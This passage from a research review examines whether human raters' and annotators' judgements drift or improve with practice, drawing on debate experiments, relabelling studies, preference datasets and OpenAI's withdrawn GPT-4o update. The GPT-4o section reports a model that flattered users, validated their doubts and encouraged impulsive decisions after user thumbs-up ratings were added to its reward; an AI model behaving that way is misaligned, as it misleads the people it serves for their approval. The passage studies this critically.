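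Teams may also revise criteria for reasons unrelated to quality. In interviews for *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), one of ten participants described colleagues who kept only the requirements they thought the language model could get right.

### A larger study of changing standards

A study with nine or ten graders can show that criteria can change, but not how often they do. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas written by AI and one drawn from a published paper in the researcher's field. The human idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know in advance that it would be. They scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an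 overall mark from 0 to 10.

The repeated idea gained 0.44 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the group may not have become more lenient. Individual marks were much less steady, with a test–retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A person's mark had to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed ordinary inconsistency. The estimated weight of each quality in the overall mark did not change significantly between rounds.

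Stable priorities do not contradict criteria drift, because the larger study tests only whether people reweigh a fixed set of criteria. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants eight qualities in advance and no way to add others, whereas most participants in the EvalGen study changed their criteria by adding new ones or redefining existing ones.

Between rounds, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first round's ratings and used it to choose the AI-written ideas for the second. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. But the repeated idea had gained 0.44 points without changing, so the researchers subtracted each person's shift on that idea and got a difference of −0.16. They conclude that the apparent gain came from drift in people's standards. But the interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so there could still be a real gain, even one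 larger than 0.29. The experiment shows that a small rise in ratings is weak evidence that a system has improved, because ratings of an unchanged idea can rise as much.

The researchers could not tell which round's marks were better because nobody carried out the ideas. Participants may have marked the repeated idea differently because they remembered it, understood the form better or had read something new.

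### Whether judging one debate helps with the next question

When the right answer is known, researchers can check whether a change of mind was an improvement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right.

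The questions covered ten subtopics in each of ten areas of science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a subtopic, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Some participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, true or false. Others read a debate but then answered a question about a different subtopic in the same area.

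| What the person judged | Final question | People | Correct before | Correct after | Mean confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Same as before | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, 68 |
| Debate | Different subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53, 57 |
| Single adviser | Same as before | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57, 73 |

In the first group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way. Random second guesses wouldn't produce this pattern, because about 35% of those who started out wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who started out right. Debate therefore moved people towards the correct answers on these questions (p = 0.028). But they had started below the 50% expected from guessing, and their final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is not reliably above it.

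The people with a single adviser became much more confident but no more accurate. Tian's robot users, by contrast, steered better with the teaching robot but didn't report any improvement.

Carro and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their suggestion that the benefit of debate carries over to related subtopics. The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% compares answers to different questions, so the second question may just have been easier. They report no comparison with people who answered the same questions before reading any debate, which would have shown how hard the questions were. The final score was also not significantly above chance. It nearly matches the first group's final score, as the researchers point out, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

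Even a clear result would not have shown that people's judgement had improved in general. In one example, the debate is about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the later question asks whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had existed could use that fact to answer the later question, but might be no better at spotting a bad argument about an unrelated subject such as nuclear fusion.

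Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate so that one debate couldn't affect a person's judgement of another, but this means the study can't show whether people become better judges with practice. Testing this would require participants to judge many debates on unrelated subjects, with some participants learning the right answer after each one, and a comparison group to judge the final debates without any practice.

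## Whether annotators' labels change with practice

Participants in the debate experiments judged one debate each, but working annotators judge hundreds or thousands of items. Researchers have looked for learning among these annotators in two ways. Some have annotators relabel the same items after a gap and compare the two sets of labels. Others follow annotators through a long job in which every item is new and compare their accuracy at the start and the end.

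Relabelling keeps the items fixed, but it is less useful for telling improvement from unsteadiness. Suppose an annotator answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p the first time and q the second. If her mistakes fall at random, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

An annotator who labels the same items twice repeats 66% of her answers if her accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, 66% if it falls from 90% to 70%, and 68% if it stays at 80%. A project that filtered its preference data by self-consistency would treat all three cases almost identically. Researchers with an answer key could tell them apart, because the improving annotator changes 27% of her answers from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, while the steady one changes 16% in each direction. Without a key, researchers can still check whether more labels move from one category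 to another than move back, since random slips should move about as many in each direction.

Tracking annotators across new items requires some measure of accuracy from the beginning, since there is nothing else to compare. Average accuracy can stay flat while some people improve and others get worse. It can also rise without anyone learning, if the less accurate people leave. For example, if half of a group is right 95% of the time and the other half 80%, the average rises from 87.5% to 95% when the less accurate half quits.

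### The same dialogues three weeks later

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to label 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten of the annotators were experts in psychology or communication, and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents. They marked which of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, they saw in each dialogue. They also listed the influencer's intentions, the teenager's reactions and the possible consequences of giving in.

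All annotators attended training on the definitions before starting. Each then labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again from scratch in the fourth week. Together, the repeated sets covered 150 dialogues.

For the average technique, only 65% of the labels that annotators applied in the first round reappeared in the second. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, because the annotators added almost as many new labels as they dropped.

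Some of this was probably noise, but the changes were lopsided. The most common switch, from the technique "Liking" to "Labeling", occurred 15 times. Annotators used "Liking" 25% less in the second round and "Labeling" 46% more. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that annotators were replacing broad, intuitive categories with more specific ones. That seems plausible, although these are the largest shifts among 20 techniques, and a few large shifts would occur by chance.

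Experts changed in different ways from non-experts:

| Average per dialogue | Experts, first round | Experts, second round | Non-experts, first round | Non-experts, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 2.06 | 2.29 | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Intentions | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Reactions | 1.40 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Consequences | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |

Experts listed almost one more consequence per dialogue in the second round. Annotators found that round more demanding, but fatigue is a poor explanation for the longer lists because tired people usually write less. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but the content of the answers also changed. Second-round answers were more often broader and more detailed than narrower and vaguer, and they more often described a consequence as possible than as certain.

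Agreement between annotators did not change significantly. It went from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell slightly, from 0.290 to 0.286, among non-experts. Experts, who showed the clearest signs of improvement, changed their technique labels less than non-experts did. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.514, against 0.394 for non-experts.

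Annotators took 5.9 minutes per dialogue in the second round, down from 6.6 in the first. Familiarity with the dialogues can't fully explain this, because they also sped up during the main batch, where every dialogue was new. Their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, and they rated their own competence higher. But on a separate workload questionnaire, they rated their performance lower than before. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as learners becoming aware of their mistakes, though it might equally reflect fatigue after a long month.

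### Training language models on early and late labels

Nobody had a list of correct techniques for these dialogues, so the researchers tested the labels' quality indirectly. They kept the techniques that at least three of the five annotators had marked, and used either the first-round or the second-round labels to teach a language model the task. They then tested the model on 800 dialogues from the main batch. The score is the number of techniques that both the model and the annotators chose, divided by the number that either chose. For example, if the annotators chose flattery and liking and the model chose flattery and gratitude, the model would score 1/3.

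| Model | First-round labels | Second-round labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 3 examples | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 10 examples | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 30 examples | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.268 | 0.275 |

Second-round labels did better every time. The gains were small, though with 30 examples the difference was about three times the usual variation between runs. But under a looser rule that accepted any technique two annotators had marked, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

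Markiewicz and colleagues conclude that the quality of the labels probably improved. The test labels are a problem for this inference, because the same 25 people supplied them after a calibration session between the first round and the main batch. In that session, the researchers answered questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings, without discussing any particular dialogue.

If the session led everyone to use "Liking" more narrowly, first-round labels would follow the old usage, while the main batch and the second round would follow the new one. A model trained on second-round labels would then score higher even if the new usage were worse. The result is good evidence that second-round labels are more like the labels this group gave between the two rounds. The researchers could test whether they are also more accurate by having an independent panel label the test dialogues.

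The session also makes it hard to tell whether practice caused the change. A few clarifications could have shifted many labels in one afternoon, and a comparison group that attended the session but skipped the main batch would have shown how many. The researchers propose adding tasks with checkable answers in future work.

### Smaller repeats that point different ways

Other teams have repeated items on a smaller scale, with mixed results. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. To find out whether the task was changing their reactions, the team showed each of them 80 of the items again under new identifiers.

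One annotator gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. Most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", and very few involved "annoying".

The first annotator felt increasingly irritated by the phrase, but the share of uses they marked as annoying did not rise over the 1,000 items. The second annotator's share rose from 5.6% of the 2026 uses in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, although the trend over the whole job was not quite significant. In a later set, the first annotator marked 18% of 2026 uses as annoying, up from about 12%, while the second annotator's share fell back to 5%. The two annotators' labels changed at different times and in different directions, but neither annotator was wrong, since they were asked only what annoyed them.

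At first glance, annotators in a repeat with a longer gap seem to have converged. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated how subjective 1,000 texts were, from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones, at 0.58 and 0.42, but correlated with each other at 0.68. The first time, no two of the three annotators' scores on these texts had correlated above 0.24.

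The way the texts were chosen could explain most of this rise in agreement, even if the two annotators had not arrived at a shared standard. The researchers had picked 220 of the 250 texts because one annotator's original score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those scores were presumably flukes, such as a hasty reading or a slip of the slider, and flukes seldom repeat, so agreement on these texts would rise the second time even if nobody had learned anything. On the full set of 1,000 texts, the same two annotators had correlated at 0.63, so their second ratings mostly returned them to their usual level of agreement.

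The annotators didn't remember their earlier scores, though they recognised some of the texts. One suggested that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started to look for signs of objectivity and probably scored the next texts lower. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so effects like this would have made their scores diverge for reasons unrelated to learning.

In the third case, annotators agreed less as the work went on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Each tweet appeared only once, so each batch contained different tweets. Agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

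Working faster doesn't seem to explain why the students agreed less over time. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had levelled off. They also spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about. But two of the students started giving the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were paying less attention.

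The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had worked. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time are in a similar state of mind, and that coursework deadlines later disrupted the students' schedules.

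An agreement of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task where the line between negative and neutral was often unclear. The labelling software hid the students' answers from one another, but students in the same room could still talk. If they did confer, the early figures overstate how well they agreed independently, and part of the decline only reflects that they stopped conferring. In any case, lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, because three students who had each learned something different about irony would also have started to disagree.

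### Nine million labels from steady workers

The largest record of annotators at work shows hardly any change. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed nine million annotations of images from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers described part of a picture, wrote questions and answers about it, or checked other people's questions and answers. Hata and colleagues had expected fatigue to lower quality. They concentrated on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, each containing several annotations:

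| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing part of a picture | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The typical worker's accuracy changed by only about three points in either direction, so the averages don't result from large gains and losses cancelling out. Practice did make workers faster, cutting the time to check one question and answer from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

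Workers had little to learn in these tasks, such as saying whether a dog in a picture is catching a frisbee. They also needed a 95% approval rating from earlier jobs, so people who struggle with written instructions were less likely to get in. Only a quarter of those who described pictures reached the 100-task threshold, and only about one in twenty of those who wrote or checked questions did. The workers who stayed still produced between 66% and 95% of each dataset, so their steadiness is reassuring about most of the labels, but it is little evidence about the people who left.

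In a follow-up experiment, Hata and colleagues varied how accurate workers had to be. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% whether the requirement was 70% or 96%, but the stricter requirement made workers leave. Of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their score, 200 stopped after falling below that requirement. Some of them might have improved with more practice or an explanation of their errors, but they left too early to tell.

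Accuracy here meant approval by a majority of other workers or, for workers who checked annotations, agreement with the majority. This can penalise a worker who learns to notice something that most others miss. However, the majority was reliable on these tasks. The researchers checked 1,000 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 98.2% of them. A more serious gap is that the measure covered only whether an annotation was true. Workers' descriptions became slightly more repetitive over time, and about 7% of the workers who described pictures relied on stock phrases that fit almost any image. Their descriptions were still correct, so their accuracy was unaffected.

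The records may also miss learning that happens quickly. Each checking task contained 50 questions and answers, so a worker who needed 300 judgements to understand the job, as the Hopper contractor did, would have finished learning in her sixth task. The median long-term checker completed 181 tasks. Hata and colleagues mention "a very brief learning curve over the first few tasks" for many workers. When they used the first 200 tasks to predict a worker's final accuracy, a curve that allowed for an early adjustment was off by 1.4 points on average, while the worker's plain average was off by 3.0. A flat line therefore described the later work well but fit the first tasks less closely.

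### Image labels with an answer key

CIFAR-10H is a smaller dataset that records each worker's labels from the first item and has correct answers to check them against. Its 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compares each worker's accuracy on their first 100 images with their accuracy on the last 100. The paper needed realistic examples of changing accuracy to test a method for deciding when an AI system should hand a case to a person.

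Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for only 18 workers, or 0.7% of the total. A worker with a steady accuracy of 95%, about the average for the dataset, would rarely show a fall that large by chance. Other workers did well on the same images, so the images didn't cause the falls. Half of the 18 passed the attention checks, which are simple test questions meant to catch people who aren't trying. One worker who passed got only about 15% right for a stretch in the middle of the session and then recovered completely.

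Mou and colleagues looked for declines and didn't count the workers who improved by as much. With accuracy at 95%, few had room to improve that much. Comparing the two halves of a session is also a poor way to detect early learning. If someone labels 80% of the first ten images correctly and 95% of the rest, those ten images lower the first-half score by only 1.5 points. One of the 18 improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, and then slipped, but comparing halves shows only the decline.

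### How the findings could fit together

The large amount of relabelling in one study is largely compatible with the flat accuracy in another. Suppose a worker who checks questions and answers agrees with the majority 88% of the time throughout. If her errors fall at random, the formula for repeated answers implies that she would give the same answer twice 79% of the time. A relabelling study would show that she had changed about a fifth of her answers, while a study that followed her accuracy over time would show no change. Some items are harder than others, so her errors probably aren't entirely random, and the true share of changed answers would be lower. Even so, much of the instability in repeated labels could occur without any trend in quality.

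The lopsided changes in the social influence labels are harder to dismiss as noise, and the main reason for them is probably the difficulty of the task. The annotators had to distinguish 20 overlapping techniques, on which even experts agreed only moderately. They spent more than three hours on their first 30 dialogues, whereas a Mechanical Turk worker could check 30 questions and answers in a little over two minutes. The social influence annotators evidently still had more to learn after their training, while most of the Mechanical Turk workers seem to have needed only a few tasks to learn theirs.

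*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) also reports that crowd workers got better over time at another difficult task, judging whether public statements were true. Some of the statements were about COVID-19, so later judgements may also have benefited from better information about the disease.

Instructions affect how much annotators have left to learn. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to decide whether building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. Those given precise rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for those told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Previous annotation experience made about a sixth as much difference as the rules did.

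The researchers defined correct answers by the precise rules, under which a ramp without a handrail doesn't count as barrier-free. People given the vague instruction couldn't discover this, however many entrances they looked at. Practice can sharpen distinctions annotators have already been taught, and may help them notice new ones, but it can't reveal a requirement nobody has mentioned. Flat accuracy could therefore mean that workers learned all the rules at the start, or that they never had a chance to learn some of them.

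A more decisive study would combine the two designs on a difficult task. Researchers would scatter items with known answers through a long job, starting with the first item, repeat some of them later, and keep the records of people who quit. CIFAR-10H has known answers and the complete sequence, but it has no repeated items and its task is not difficult.

Practice also affects some comparisons between chatbot answers more than others. Choosing between a right and a wrong answer to a simple sum is like naming the animal in a picture, and an annotator's hundredth judgement should be about as good as the tenth. Deciding which of two medical answers is more helpful is more like labelling social influence, so early and late judgements are more likely to differ.

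## Evidence from preference datasets and deployed chatbots

To find out whether early and late judgements differ in the data that trains language models, a researcher needs to know who gave each label, when, and how they would later judge the same answer. Companies keep most of this data private, and public datasets rarely cover all three. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure how stable people's judgements are in two public datasets. They argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

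Their argument draws on the ideas of non-attitudes and constructed preferences, from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. For example, a person may find a chatbot's neutral answer about a controversial celebrity balanced one day and evasive the next.

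A learner differs from both because she has an opinion based on a misunderstanding, and once she has corrected the misunderstanding, she should keep her new view.

### Identical answers with different scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then chatted with some of 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100.

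Ghafouri and colleagues searched this dataset for cases where one person had scored nearly identical material twice, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. An appendix gives 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the true extent of the problem is unclear. They then picked out 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, and sorted them by reading them:

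| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

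These cases can't show how common unstable ratings are, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. The researchers acknowledge that the categories are a matter of interpretation. The scores of 47 and 1 could come from a learner who had just realised that the chatbot was repeating her, but the researchers don't report which score came first.

Probably little time passed between the scores, too. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model together, and short answers can easily be identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." Few people would type that sentence twice in about an hour and get exactly the same reply, so this participant probably saw both copies on one screen. The participant scored them 100 and 50. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score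 of exactly 50, which might mean that the participant didn't move the slider.

The three scores for the greeting can't all come from one screen, so at least some of the differences are between scores given on separate occasions. But where both copies appeared on the same screen, learning can't explain the different scores.

### Similar requests with different scores

The other dataset comes from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 people to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer them helpfully. Each person scored every prompt once, in random order, and the median session took 65 minutes. Participants saw only the prompts, so their scores aren't preferences between answers.

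Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. Of 673 pairs of scores, 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers considered one request worse than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. According to the detailed results, in about 106 of the 240 gaps, people gave the worse request the higher score, as the researchers thought they should.

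The three pairs that make the same request in different words are better evidence. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for one of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues also wanted to know how inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

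inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's scores

A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than their scores in general. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts the mean rating by over 13 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

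Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering out the less consistent raters. The 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To count changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and checked whether a majority scored each prompt as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half, which is equivalent to filtering, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

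Some of these flips might also have occurred with any two halves. Li and colleagues aimed to have 64% of the prompts near the middle of the harm scale, where replacing a few raters can easily change the majority.

### Whether a consistency filter discards learners

The main objection to filtering is that people who are learning also look inconsistent, so a filter might discard those who have improved. The PluriHarms ratio is a poor test of this because it compares different prompts from a single session instead of the same prompt at two different times.

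Learning during the session could still affect the ratio. Suppose someone's scores have a variance of 300 within a theme and 600 overall, a ratio of 0.5. Halfway through, she realises that her scores have been too low and scores everything 20 points higher from then on. Because the prompts come in random order, this adds about 100 to both variances. Her ratio rises to 0.57, which makes her look slightly less consistent.

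A more serious problem is that the ratio favours people who judge by topic. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about weapons a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 40. Another reads each request closely and gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each topic, from least to most dangerous. The first rater has a ratio of 0 and the second has a ratio of about 1, so a filter would keep the first and drop the second. A rater who began by judging topics and learned to read the details would become less consistent by this measure as her judgement improved.

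This could also help explain why the more consistent raters gave higher scores. Someone who reacts to an alarming topic will mark down even harmless prompts about it. Ghafouri and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency, but they had no correct scores to compare against, so they couldn't tell which half of the raters was right. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

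The objection applies more directly to the check the researchers recommend for future projects. Annotators would see 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. Projects would then exclude or more closely review annotators who often disagreed with themselves. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

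The effect of this check on a learner's labels depends on how many comparisons separate the two showings. The Hopper contractor misjudged 300 comparisons before rereading her instructions, then judged 400 correctly. If repeats appeared 20 comparisons after the originals, she would see only about 3% of the repeated comparisons once before rereading and once after. She would look reliable, and all 300 early labels would stay in the dataset. If repeats appeared 350 comparisons later, that share would be 86%. She would contradict herself in those cases whenever height and distance favoured different clips, and a strict filter might discard her 400 good labels along with the bad ones.

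Showing some items a third time would help, because a learner's second and third answers should agree, while a person with no real opinion would probably keep changing theirs. Agreement wouldn't prove that the later answers were better, since someone can also settle on a new mistake, but it would give the project a reason to review an evaluator's early labels before dropping her.

### What preference datasets leave out

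Most public datasets don't allow even the simpler check. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack repeated items or information about timing. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, researchers can usually see the prompt, the candidate answers and the label. Timestamps are often available, but annotator IDs are less reliable, and records of each person's earlier work are usually missing.

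Timestamps without annotator IDs aren't much use for detecting learning. If labels improve between March and June, the same annotators may have learned or the vendor may have replaced them. Even with IDs, the dataset also needs to show how much experience annotators started with, because someone labeling for the first time in one dataset might have already labeled thousands of examples elsewhere.

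PRISM is unusually detailed. It includes an ID for each participant, their familiarity with language models, the turn number within each conversation, and each conversation's end time and duration, so a researcher could compare a person's first conversation with their sixth. But participants chose their own topics, so the sixth conversation might get higher ratings because its questions were easier. Participants also continued each conversation with the model they had rated highest at the start, which makes later answers hard to compare with the opening ones. The dataset doesn't preserve the order in which answers appeared on screen.

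Individual records are particularly important when a few people do most of the work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 28 of the 115 annotators for Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness supplied most of the preferences. Those 28 had plenty of time to learn, so beginners' mistakes may make up only a small share of the data. But the dataset contains aggregated preferences, so outsiders can't follow any of the 28 over time. The paper also introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that keeps each person's choices separate and includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

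In a small project by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two annotators marked annoying uses of a phrase, and the team recorded the labelling order. From this record, they could see that one annotator's rate of marking uses as annoying had jumped between two batches labelled on different days, with no trend within either batch. Because the items came in random order, the jump should have affected every group of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups were safer than the overall rate.

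Random order also lets researchers test, without repeating any prompts, whether judgements change during a session. In PluriHarms, about 20 of the 100 raters would have seen any given prompt among their first 30, and about 20 among their last 30. A researcher who knew each rater's order could compare the two groups' scores for that prompt, but the comparison wouldn't show whether learning or fatigue caused any change.

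### How developers prepare annotators

Developers put more effort into training annotators before the work begins than into measuring how they change during it. For *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI-written text sounds in 47 languages, researchers held live training sessions and tested annotators on examples the researchers had already labelled. Expert annotators who scored below 80% had to retrain. The practice tests were in English, so they couldn't show whether someone would misjudge tone in another language. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, also reports a mandatory calibration phase before annotators' work counted.

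Such training can keep some mistakes out of the dataset, but it can also teach annotators habits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA. Annotators chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". One vendor's annotators often chose "better", while another's more often hedged. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained people, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. The second vendor's prompts may also have been easier, with less difference between the answers.

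More than 6,400 people worked on NVIDIA's dataset. Each comparison in the final version has three judgements, an average of about 19 judgements per person. If the work was spread fairly evenly, few people had much chance to learn while doing it, and the dataset depends heavily on what they knew beforehand. The project set entry requirements, such as a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming.

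The project also filtered out disagreement. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose four annotators miss an error in a polished answer and favour it with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1, while a fifth notices the error and gives −2. The published score is 2, and the score from the only annotator who noticed the error is discarded. The same rule is useful when most annotators know the subject, because it then removes the score of the one who doesn't.

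Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute it partly to this filtering. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well annotators agreed before filtering, and it can't show whether anyone's judgement changed.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes retraining annotators and filtering out poor labels as the usual remedies for substandard work. Retraining improves only later labels, so a project still has to decide what to do with the earlier ones, and relabelling them costs money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that drift, which could at least help a project find the labels that need checking.

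Outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the largest companies do any of this. Lambert lists as an open question how repetitive labelling affects people's preferences. He adds that the secrecy of industrial RLHF makes it hard to check whether models behave in line with the instructions given to annotators.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Ordinary users also provide feedback, usually without training or instructions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

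OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why a GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

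Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate reactions and had not sufficiently accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later post, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user metrics looked good, pay more attention to hands-on testing, and in some cases invite volunteers to try a model before launch.

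The episode is fairly good evidence that immediate ratings can reward the wrong behaviour. A user who asks about quitting her job may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls the plan brilliant, long before she finds out whether it was. But the update included several changes, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

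There is much less evidence here about users who are learning. OpenAI's remark about interactions evolving fits people enjoying flattery at first and coming to distrust it, but it also fits other explanations, such as people asking a chatbot more personal questions as they get used to it. According to the later post, far more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year before. That is a change in how they used ChatGPT, but not necessarily in how well they judged its answers. Neither post includes data on the same users over time.

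The testers had studied OpenAI's guidelines for its models and judged the update partly by those, while users judged whether an answer pleased or helped them. Their disagreement therefore isn't evidence of learning either, since an experienced user could still prefer the flattering version.

OpenAI could test whether users are learning by asking them to rate a new answer and re-rate a similar one they had approved weeks earlier. If regular users marked down flattery they had once liked, while people new to ChatGPT still approved of it, experience would be a likely reason. Long-term satisfaction alone would be harder to interpret, because it could rise if users learned to recognise good advice or if they got used to the chatbot's praise.

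## Methods for correcting feedback that changes over time

The simplest way to keep beginners' mistakes out of a dataset is to leave out the labels people make while learning. Many annotation projects do this with a practice round. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which presents a dataset of arguments with unstated parts, describes one example. The annotators went through the guidelines with an expert and then each labelled a training batch alone. The expert reviewed these batches, mainly for systematic errors, before the main annotation began.

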